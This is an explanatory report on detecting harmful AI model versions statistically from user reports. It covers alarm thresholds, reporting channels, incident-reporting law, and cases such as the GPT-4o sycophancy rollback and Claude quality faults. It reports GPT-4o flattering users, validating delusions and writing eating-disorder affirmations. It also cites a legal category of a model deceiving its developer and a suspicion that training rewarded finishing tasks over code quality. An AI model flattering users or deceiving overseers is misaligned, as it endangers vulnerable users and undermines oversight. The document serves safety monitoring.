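# Detecting Harmful AI Model Versions from User Reports

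## What is a harm signal in user reports, and who collects the reports?

A harm signal is a pattern in user reports strong enough to justify investigating whether one version of an AI system does more harm than another. Companies that run chatbots change the underlying model several times a year, sometimes without an announcement, and other firms train the same models further for their own customers. When a version gives dangerous medical advice or reinforces a user's delusion, users may notice before the developer does, and some will complain. Drug and vaccine regulators have long collected reports of suspected side effects and used statistics to search them for harmful products. Researchers know much less about how well the same methods would identify harmful AI versions, or how often they would wrongly flag harmless ones.

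A model version is one specific set of weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Users use a deployed version, which combines the weights with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), settings and surrounding software. A company can therefore change the deployed version without changing the weights. A fine-tuned version is an existing model that has been trained further, often by another party and for fewer users. A user report is a statement by a user, or by someone else affected, that a particular AI system did something harmful or wrong.

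### From one harm to an alarm

Suppose a company replaces version A of its chatbot with version B, which agrees more readily with people who want to stop taking a prescribed medicine. When a woman with epilepsy asks about her tablets, B encourages her to stop taking them, and a week later she has a seizure. Her brother reads the conversation, connects it to the seizure, and uses the report button to describe what happened. The company groups his report with others about medication advice and counts 16 that week, compared with about 10 in a usual week under version A. The count is over the limit set in advance for a statistical test, which triggers an alarm. Engineers then put the same questions to both versions, read the transcripts behind the reports, and check what else changed that week. They may confirm that B gives the dangerous answer more often, or find that it doesn't and close the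 case.

The signal is the alarm, which comes before anyone has shown that B caused the harm. If the brother had never opened the conversation, the seizure would not have been counted. Another user might report advice that was correct, and this false report would be counted. The count is therefore a distorted measure of harm, but it is the only measure a test uses.

### Thresholds and errors

The test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption the investigator keeps unless there is evidence against it. Here, the null hypothesis is that version B is no more harmful than version A. The test raises an alarm when the number of reports reaches a threshold. There are four possible outcomes, because B may or may not be more harmful and the alarm may or may not sound.

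| | B is no more harmful than A (null hypothesis true) | B is more harmful than A (null hypothesis false) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | False alarm | Harm detected |
| **No alarm** | Correct silence | Missed harm |

Power is the probability of landing in the upper right cell when B is more harmful. Statisticians also call a false alarm a type 1 error, and they write α for the highest false alarm probability they will accept.

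If reports in the example arrive independently and version A draws an average of ten a week, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of scattered events. With the threshold at 16 reports, a harmless version B sets off the alarm in 4.9% of weeks. A version that doubles the expected reports to 20 sets it off in 84% of weeks, but one that raises them by half, to 15, does so in only 43%. Raising the threshold to 20 cuts false alarms to 0.3% of weeks, but it also cuts the chance of detecting the doubling to 53% and the smaller rise to 12%. With the same data, no threshold improves both the false alarm rate and the chance of detection.

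These percentages account only for chance. If a newspaper story makes people twice as likely to complain, the count will probably pass 16 even if version B is harmless. The 4.9% also applies to a single check, so a company that checks every week has another chance of a false alarm each time. Drug-safety statisticians face both problems, and *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) proposes a way to correct for them together. The share of alarms that turn out to be false is a different quantity from the 4.9%, because it also depends on how many versions are harmful.

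Here, "signal detection" always has its drug-safety meaning, which is searching a database of reports for a product and a side effect that occur together more often than expected. The phrase also has a meaning in psychology, where signal detection theory describes how an observer tells a faint signal from background noise. The theory grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, and psychologists use it to separate how well the observer can tell the two apart from how ready the observer is to answer "yes". The psychologists' table has the same four cells, and a threshold corresponds to that readiness.

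### What tests before release can miss

Before releasing a model, developers test it in controlled settings for failures that somebody has already thought of, using evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), these tests miss behaviour that emerges only in deployment, attacks, and uses that nobody foresaw. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) adds that a system may perform differently once someone connects it to a web browser or another tool.

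Even a harm on the developer's list can be too rare to show up in testing. Drug trials have the same weakness, because they enrol too few people to reveal rare side effects. If a dangerous answer occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of producing it, while a product with ten million conversations a day produces it about a hundred times daily. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025. At that rate, roughly 1.3 million people a week would be in a situation where a bad answer could be fatal.

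Companies also run automated monitors over live conversations. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services, in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure does not apply to harmful advice. A better reason to want user reports is that some harms happen outside the conversation. The seizure in the example does not appear in the chat log until somebody writes it down.

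### The channels and what they record

To compare versions, an investigator needs to know which version each report concerns, when the conversation took place, what harm followed and, ideally, what the model wrote. The investigator also needs to know how many conversations or users each version had, because 16 reports from a thousand users is a much higher rate than 16 from a million. No public channel supplies all of this information.

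In-product feedback, such as a thumbs-down or a report button, comes closest to providing the data needed to detect a harmful version. The company's servers can attach the version, time and transcript to each complaint, and the company knows how many people use the product. Companies seldom publish this data. Stein and Dunlop gave competition and privacy as the reasons in 2024, and Mengesha and colleagues found in 2026 that usage data was still missing or private for most kinds of AI harm.

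Social media posts are public and fast. OpenAI learned largely from such posts that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users too much, and it then withdrew the update. But Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that posts favour problems that make good viral content. The flattery affected everyone who used the product and was easy to make fun of. A fault that affects a small group and doesn't make an amusing screenshot may never spread.

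Two public catalogues collect AI incidents, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and covers alleged harms and near misses to people, property or the environment. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically gathers news reports from around the world. Both may date an event by its news coverage, which can come months after the conversation. By then, the company may have replaced the model version involved. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) lists fuller timestamps and better data on exposure among the things public monitoring still needs.

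Flaw-disclosure schemes collect reports of specific faults, usually from people with some technical skill. Some of these schemes, called bug bounties, pay for reports. The developer handles each report separately, trying to reproduce the fault and fix it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report certain deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices. Patients and clinicians may report them voluntarily. The FDA cautions against calculating rates of these events from the reports alone. These reporting rules cover software only if it counts as a medical device, and most chatbots do not. Mengesha and colleagues note that by May 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder, although many people use general chatbots for mental health support.

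| Channel | Version | Time | Harm | Transcript | Usage denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-product feedback | Company can attach it | Exact | Often just a rating or short note | Company can attach it | Company holds it, rarely public |
| Social media | Seldom stated, guessed from the date | Time of the post | User's own words | Selected screenshots | None |
| AI Incident Database | Rarely more than the product's name | Event or news date | Described in news reports | Rare | None |
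| OECD monitor | Rarely more than the product's name | News date | Described in news reports | Rare | None |
| Flaw disclosure | Usually stated, for reproduction | Time of the test | Often potential harm | Usually the prompts and outputs | None |
| FDA device reports | Device model; software version not always | Event date | Injury, death or malfunction | Narrative instead | None |

The empty right-hand column is the biggest problem in the news catalogues. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, tried to use them to count the US conversations about suicide or self-harm in which a chatbot had encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Counted as harmful conversations, those entries represented two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because one 2025 entry was an OpenAI statement about its whole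 user base and another was an assessment of chatbot personas across several platforms. The OECD monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the team removed duplicates and composite stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The catalogues could not provide a rate, so the team combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of web traffic. By this estimate, harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million while all conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell by almost half in the same year that the news entries multiplied. The absolute numbers are unreliable because OpenAI had measured bad replies on deliberately difficult conversations, and the estimate applies its results to every company's chatbot. The direction is more believable, though the team's own model gave only a 58.6%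 probability that use grew while harm per use fell.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both require companies to report incidents, but neither creates a flow of user reports that could be tested statistically.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to notify the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for infrastructure disruption. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice, lists early detection of risks among the aims. The Commission's reporting template has fields for software and firmware versions, so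 authorities could at least use these reports to tell one version from another.

Sources disagree on when the reporting duty in Article 73 starts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the amended Article 113, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules on high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention, so the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, has the duty start together with the high-risk rules. That seems the more workable reading,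 because no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, and Article 73 would apply to no one before then. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, with an exception for systems meant for public authorities, so it will matter a good deal whether a routine model update counts as a significant change.

General-purpose chatbots mostly fall under another provision, Article 55(1)(c), which has applied since August 2025 and which the Omnibus did not postpone. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the provision, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for such models.

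The European Commission's *Recital 170* states that anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act should also be able to complain to the market surveillance authority. Since July 2026, the AI Office has been able to use its own powers after such a complaint if the same company makes both the model and the product, as with most large chatbots. But a complaint has to allege a breach of the law. The brother in the example would know that B gave his sister bad advice, but he probably wouldn't know which article it infringed.

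SB 53 is narrower. Sidhu and colleagues set out its four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

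A frontier developer has 15 days to report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition starting in 2027. A version that persuades scattered individuals to stop taking their medication would probably fit none of the four kinds of incident in that definition.

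Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement for European authorities to pool or publish the reports they receive, and no requirement for public disclosure in the American laws. The EU also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on the monitoring plans.

### A proposal: aggregated individual reporting

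Jessica Dai, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Benjamin Recht and Irene Chen propose a type of reporting system that would fit the problem better. People affected by one particular AI system report their own experiences with it. An administrator aggregates the reports over time to describe how the AI system behaves, and decides which results would lead to action, such as a return to the previous version.

This kind of reporting differs from the news catalogues because all reports must concern one system. A catalogue entry may involve any AI system, and often the complaint is about the people using it. Dai and colleagues give the example of an entry on New Orleans police who used banned facial-recognition software, where the complaint was about the use of the software rather than any particular output. One can count such entries by type and severity, but dividing the counts by the number of times people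 used a given product would be meaningless, even if someone published that number.

The closest working model is VAERS, the US system for reports of adverse events after vaccination. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run it and look for vaccines with more reports of a condition than expected, since a single report is not enough to establish a problem. Early in the COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Only later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the excess appeared to be limited to younger men, and Dai and colleagues think analysts would have found this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start. They contrast VAERS with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards each complaint to the bank concerned for a response. Academics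 have found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted.

Who should run such a mechanism for AI is an open question. The developer knows when it changed the model and can withdraw a version within hours, but it can also ignore or hide an awkward result. An outside body, such as a regulator or a charity, is independent but has almost no information beyond the reports. The organisation that buys the system falls between the two. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects clinicians' notes on the errors of an AI scribe, a tool that writes up medical appointments. The hospital system can then pass what it learns to the scribe's maker.

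Dai and colleagues concede that the reports may be poor. People may not know the mechanism exists or may find it tiresome, and a coordinated group could flood it, as happens with online reviews. They think only a working system can settle these questions, and they know of no public one in mainstream use for AI. The evidence so far is the scribe study, which grouped clinicians' comments after the fact, and a statistical method for detecting lending discrimination, which tests reports in sequence while limiting false alarms.

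## Have user reports exposed bad AI versions in practice?

User complaints have led companies to at least three faulty deployed versions since 2025. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days, while Anthropic twice took weeks to find the cause of complaints about its Claude models. The ChatGPT update had new weights, and it was the only one of the three whose replies were plainly dangerous to people. In both Claude cases, the weights stayed the same while the servers, settings and prompts around them changed, and users mostly got worse answers and code.

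### GPT-4o, April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The rollout finished on Friday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff spent the next two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they started returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that free users were already back on the previous version and that paying users would follow later that day.

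OpenAI therefore recognised the problem three days after the rollout began, started the rollback after four days and finished it after about five. It does not say when the first complaints arrived, but they came early enough to inform its judgement by Sunday.

Users complained of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. OpenAI acknowledged that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that this could affect users' mental health.

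Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch checks measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

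OpenAI's explanation of the cause changed slightly over three days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second was more cautious and described several changes. During training, a model learns to produce replies that score well on a set of reward signals, and this update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

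Thumbs ratings would have been a poor way to catch this version, because training had pushed the model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up. The A/B test then relied partly on the same ratings. A statistical test for a rise in thumbs-down ratings might have raised no alarm, or even shown the update to be an improvement. Written complaints were more useful because people could say that the model praised everything, which a user rating a single pleasant reply had no reason to notice.

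### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's first case took much longer, because three faults overlapped and each affected only some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the first fault to 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

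The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on one type of server. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's text) that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

The third came from a rewrite of the code that selects each token, which exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong ones. Engineers had removed a December 2024 workaround that hid the fault because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed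 the change there too as a precaution.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints had persisted and become more frequent. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic described two resolved faults on 9 September, said on 12 September that staff had identified the causes, and linked to the full account on 17 September. Users waited 35 days from the first fault for a public description of it and 43 days for the full account.

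A calculation with invented complaint rates shows why a fault of this size is hard to see. Suppose Claude normally draws 1,000 complaints a week, and a request sent to the wrong server is three times as likely as any other to cause one. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the expected total rises to 1,016. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, here about 32, so 16 extra complaints can't be distinguished from normal variation. If 16% of requests went to the wrong server all week, the expected total would be 1,320, about ten standard deviations above normal. The real share was that high for only an hour, but Anthropic did see negative reports jump on 29 August.

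Even then, staff did not immediately connect the jump to a traffic change they considered standard. The reports seemed to contradict one another because routing was "sticky". Someone whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have later messages sent there too, while a colleague saw nothing unusual. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted in this period. A fault that affects few requests can therefore affect many users, so the complaint rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per request or per user.

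Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users described. The company says the evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which would let a faulty run still end in a passable answer. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. A user report could therefore give engineers a faulty conversation that they might not otherwise have been able to examine.

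User reports also helped Anthropic decide to reverse a change to Opus 3. After finding the token-selection fault in Haiku 3.5, the company noticed complaints about Opus 3 that matched the same fault, and it reversed the change there on 12 September. By then its engineers knew which symptoms mattered, which they had not known in early August.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In March 2026, programmers began to say that Claude Code had become less intelligent. The tool lets Claude read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. Anthropic started investigating early that month but again found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation. At first, neither its employees' own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problem.

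Stella Laurenzo, who works at the chipmaker AMD, measured a change in Claude that Anthropic's monitoring had not measured. Her public analysis covered 6,852 session files with 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as opening a file or running a command), according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She found that Claude had moved from studying the code before changing it towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. In mid-April Techzine reported her conclusion that the decline had begun around the start of the year.

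Two members of the Claude Code team disputed the suspicion that Anthropic had weakened the model. Boris Cherny, who is responsible for the product, pointed out that the interface now showed less of Claude's reasoning, and said this did not affect how the model worked. He also mentioned new default settings for how much computation Claude used on a task. Thariq Shihipar denied that the company weakened its models to cope with peak demand, but accepted that a change in presentation could affect how people judged performance.

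Cherny's first point is fair about the reasoning blocks, since a change in what the tool displays or records could look like a change in how much the model thinks. But it doesn't explain why Claude would start editing files before reading them. The researcher Paul Calcraft raised a third objection, about benchmark scores that people were sharing as further proof of a decline. The scores came from different sets of tasks, and he saw only small differences where the tasks overlapped. His objection weakens the benchmark evidence but doesn't affect the evidence from Laurenzo's session files.

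Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed much of what users had noticed. By 20 April the company had resolved three separate problems, and on 23 April it reset all subscribers' usage limits.

The first problem began on 4 March, when Anthropic chose to lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, the model at medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the product and made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the new default and many disliked the results. It restored the old default on 7 April. Detecting the problem probably accounted for the smaller part of that delay, since complaints had begun soon after the change and Anthropic knew exactly what it had altered.

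A change released on 26 March, meant to reduce processing, introduced a bug. The software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once if a session had been idle for an hour, but it kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude therefore kept working without remembering why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd actions. Other users complained that they were reaching their usage limits too soon. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because each request now had to process text that the system would otherwise have stored. A monitoring system that sorted reports into "poor answers" and "billing" would have split the evidence for this bug between the two categories.

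Finding it took more than a week, partly because two unrelated experiments concealed it from Anthropic's staff. The repair came on 10 April.

The third change, on 16 April, was a sentence in the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in weeks of internal tests. During the investigation it ran a broader set of evaluations, and on one of them both Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7 did 3% worse with the limit. Anthropic removed the sentence on 20 April. The limit had been introduced on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users disappointed by the new model could easily have blamed its weights instead of the prompt.

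InfoQ judged that the symptoms Laurenzo described closely matched the three causes in Anthropic's account, but that the account did not verify all her claims. The dates are the main difficulty in confirming her analysis. If the decline began around New Year, a change made on 4 March cannot explain its first two months. Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, so a comparison starting in January covers a change of model as well as the later product changes. Her data make it credible that Claude's behaviour changed, but do not show what caused it to change.

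Anthropic credited the discovery of the faults to people who used its feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. InfoQ relays a Reddit user's claim that the length limits were still in the system prompt after their announced removal. It treats the user's successful workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but this support is weak because it rests on one person's impression that output improved after a change they made themselves.

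The table shows the time from each change to its repair. For GPT-4o, the last column is the number of days until the rollback began.

| Change | Introduced | Repair | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 4 |
| Claude: requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025; on all platforms by 18 September | 30 to 44 |
| Claude: stray characters and syntax errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
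| Claude: wrong tokens selected | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 to 18 |
| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code: reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code: length limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

GPT-4o's flattery and the length limits were both fixed in four days, but for different reasons. The flattery was easy to recognise. The length limits appeared when Anthropic was already well into an investigation, and an evaluation exposed them, so this case is little evidence of how quickly user reports alone would have done so.

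### Complaints without an established cause

Users have also complained about versions in which nobody has confirmed a fault. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that many users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in the second half of 2023, and that the company denied making significant changes after release. The model may have changed, or its users may have come to expect more.

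GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, drew several kinds of complaints. The first came from people who didn't have access to it. OpenAI had given some enterprise customers access before its paying subscribers, who filled the replies to staff members' launch posts with protests, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. A count of negative posts mentioning Astra that week would have included many from people who had never used it.

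Other complaints did concern the model. On 7 September the software developer Armin Ronacher criticised the code Astra wrote, though he admired its ability to keep working on long tasks. He suspected that OpenAI's training rewarded Astra for finishing such tasks and did little to penalise bad code.

Five days later OpenAI offered a partial explanation. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a statement by the head of OpenAI's programming tool Codex that his team had worked with users to find and repair three defects:

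- "Skills", sets of instructions that people had written for earlier models, were activating too often with Astra or could prevent it from checking its own work.
- An optional experiment in managing the context could make Astra stop too early or answer an old message. By a rough estimate, it affected 4,000 to 5,000 users.
- Some wrongly configured engines measurably reduced quality for a small part of the traffic.

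These defects explain some of the Astra complaints, but nobody has published how many. If Ronacher's suspicion about training is right, the fault he described is in the weights, and these repairs would not remove it. A before-and-after comparison could not reveal it either, because Astra would have had the fault since its first day.

Many users say Google's Gemini has got worse, but there is no explanation for the decline they report. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports a poll that the technology site Android Authority ran after seeing Reddit users say that Gemini was getting "dumber". Of the more than 1,200 readers who voted, over 60% said that Gemini had got worse in recent months, just under 20% said that it hadn't, 14.6% were unsure, and 5.6% didn't use it. Excluding those who didn't use Gemini, just under 65% saw a decline.

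A random sample of 1,200 voters would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but these voters chose whether to take part, and annoyed users have more reason to vote. If people who thought Gemini had got worse were three times as likely to vote as other users, a result of 65% would mean that only about 38% of users thought so. The question also didn't specify a version or date, and "Gemini" refers to both a family of models and an assistant that Google builds into many products. Even if most users did see a decline, the poll would not help an engineer decide which change to reverse. Walker does not include a response from Google.

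### Harm to people and loss of quality

Most of this evidence concerns loss of quality, so it may overstate how well user reports expose harm. A programmer whose code stops working often finds out within minutes, has a record of the session and can post an example that others can run. Laurenzo could count what Claude did in thousands of sessions. The woman in the earlier example, who stopped her epilepsy tablets on a chatbot's advice, had no failed test to warn her and might have thought the answer helpful until she had the seizure.

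Of the cases here, only the GPT-4o update clearly concerned danger to people, and the published accounts of it describe dangerous replies rather than confirmed injuries. The user who asked for affirmations about hunger was pretending to have an eating disorder, so that conversation would not count as actual harm. It was still good evidence about the version, because a person with a real eating disorder might have received the same reply. A company that discarded every report without an injured person would lose some of its most useful reports.

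Users who were not endangered by the flattery could also complain on behalf of those who were. These cases do not show whether users would have exposed a version that harmed only a few of them.

### How the companies noticed

No published account of these cases describes finding the fault with a formal statistical test on user reports. OpenAI says it monitored for two days and reached a judgement by Sunday. Anthropic says that the frequency and persistence of complaints prompted its 2025 investigation, and that it had no clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes. Neither company mentions a threshold set in advance or a limit on false alarms. They may run such tests privately, but outsiders can't learn from these cases how well a test would have worked.

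These cases are not enough to estimate the method's error rates either. Estimating its power requires knowing about all the harmful versions, including those that nobody detected, but this list contains only faults that someone found and a company chose to explain. Estimating its false alarm rate requires knowing which waves of complaints came from versions that were no worse than before, and that is still unknown for GPT-4 in 2023 and Gemini in 2026.

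Some faults probably never reach such a list. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious to someone working with Claude directly, but can go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later. Even the misrouted Claude requests were nearly missed. The error had persisted at a low level for 24 days when Anthropic changed its traffic balancing for unrelated reasons, which made the error many times worse. Without that change, the complaints might have still looked like normal variation.

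## What does the number of reports say about the amount of harm?

The number of reports about a version depends on how often it does harm, how often people report that harm, and how often they complain when no harm has occurred. A company that sees complaints rise usually knows only the total. To estimate the amount of harm from the total, it needs information about reporting behaviour that the reports do not contain.

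Let h be the harm rate, the share of conversations in which the version does harm. Let s be the reporting rate, the share of those harmful conversations that someone reports, and let f be the share of unharmed conversations that lead to a false report. Every conversation is either harmful or not, so the two kinds of report add up:

reports per conversation = h × s + (1 − h) × f

Harm is usually rare, so 1 − h is close to 1 and the second term is close to f. An investigator who knows the number of reports and the amount of usage can calculate the left side of the equation, but the right side has three unknowns.

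### An invented example

Suppose versions A and B each have 10 million conversations. Version A does harm in 100 conversations per million, people report 5% of those harms, and every million conversations without harm produce 15 false reports. A therefore does harm 1,000 times and receives 50 true reports and 150 false ones. The table compares A with three possibilities for B. All the numbers are invented.

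| Version | Harms | True reports | False reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| B, twice the harm | 2,000 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| B, same harm, twice the reporting rate | 1,000 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| B, same harm, twice as many reports of both kinds | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The company can't tell from the count of 250 whether B does twice the harm or its users are twice as ready to report it. If the company expects 200 reports, 250 is about 3.5 standard deviations above that, so a threshold test would raise an alarm in both cases. The alarm is false if only the reporting rate has changed, and more data would put the count even more standard deviations above the expected number. With 100 million conversations, the company would expect 2,000 reports and receive 2,500, which is 11 standard deviations above.

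False reports also make a real change harder to detect. Doubling the harm raises the total by only 25%, because three-quarters of A's reports were false. Without the false reports, the count would go from 50 to 100, a rise of seven standard deviations instead of 3.5.

The total can even rise when harm falls. If B did half as much harm as A but people were twice as likely to make both true and false reports, B would receive 50 true reports and 300 false ones, 75% more than A in total. And if B did twice as much harm as A but users reported only 2.5% of it, B would receive 200 reports, as many as A.

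### The report-to-incidence ratio

An investigator who can't measure reporting behaviour may still be willing to assume that it doesn't differ too much. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) works out what an investigator can conclude under that assumption. Its method, mentioned earlier for detecting lending discrimination, looks for demographic groups that a system harms more often than average.

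The method relies on the report-to-incidence ratio (ρ), the number of reports divided by the number of harms. It differs from the reporting rate because it counts both true and false reports. Version A has a ratio of 0.2 (200 reports for 1,000 harms), although people report only 5% of its harms. The three versions of B have ratios of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.4.

Their Proposition 3.2 turns a group's share of the reports into a minimum for its relative risk, meaning its harm rate divided by the average harm rate of the whole population. Take a group G with 10% of the people and 17.5% of the reports. The proof has four steps:

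1. G's share of the reports is 1.75 times its share of the population, so its members make 1.75 times as many reports per person as the average. Call this factor G's overrepresentation.
2. For any group, reports per person equal harms per person times reports per harm. That follows from the definition of ρ.
3. Dividing G's figures by the population's gives: overrepresentation = relative risk × (G's ρ ÷ the population's ρ).
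4. Therefore relative risk = overrepresentation ÷ (G's ρ ÷ the population's ρ). If the overrepresentation is at least β, and G's ρ is at most b times the population's, the relative risk is at least β ÷ b.

In the paper's example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the system harms G at least 1.4 times as often as it harms the average person.

The same calculation applies to A and B, which each have half of the conversations. In both cases with 250 reports, B has 55.6% of the reports, so its overrepresentation is 1.11. An investigator who sets b at 1.25 gets a minimum relative risk of 0.89 and can't conclude that B is worse than average. The investigator therefore avoids a false alarm when only the reporting rate has risen, but also misses a version that does twice the harm.

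When both kinds of report double, B has 400 of 600 reports and an overrepresentation of 1.33. The investigator calculates a relative risk of at least 1.07 and wrongly concludes that B is more harmful. The algebra is correct, but B's ratio is 1.33 times the average, which exceeds the assumed limit of 1.25.

A mortgage simulation in the paper suggests that 1.25 is often too low. Dai and colleagues took US loan data from 2019 and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were healthy relative to income, then simulated different reporting patterns. In the most extreme group, the ratio was 1.4 times the average when the financially healthiest applicants were the most likely to report a refusal, 2.3 times when every refusal was reported, and 2.7 times when the financially weakest were the most likely to report. Most groups were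 closer to the average, but an investigator with real reports would not know these figures when choosing b.

### From relative risk to a harm rate

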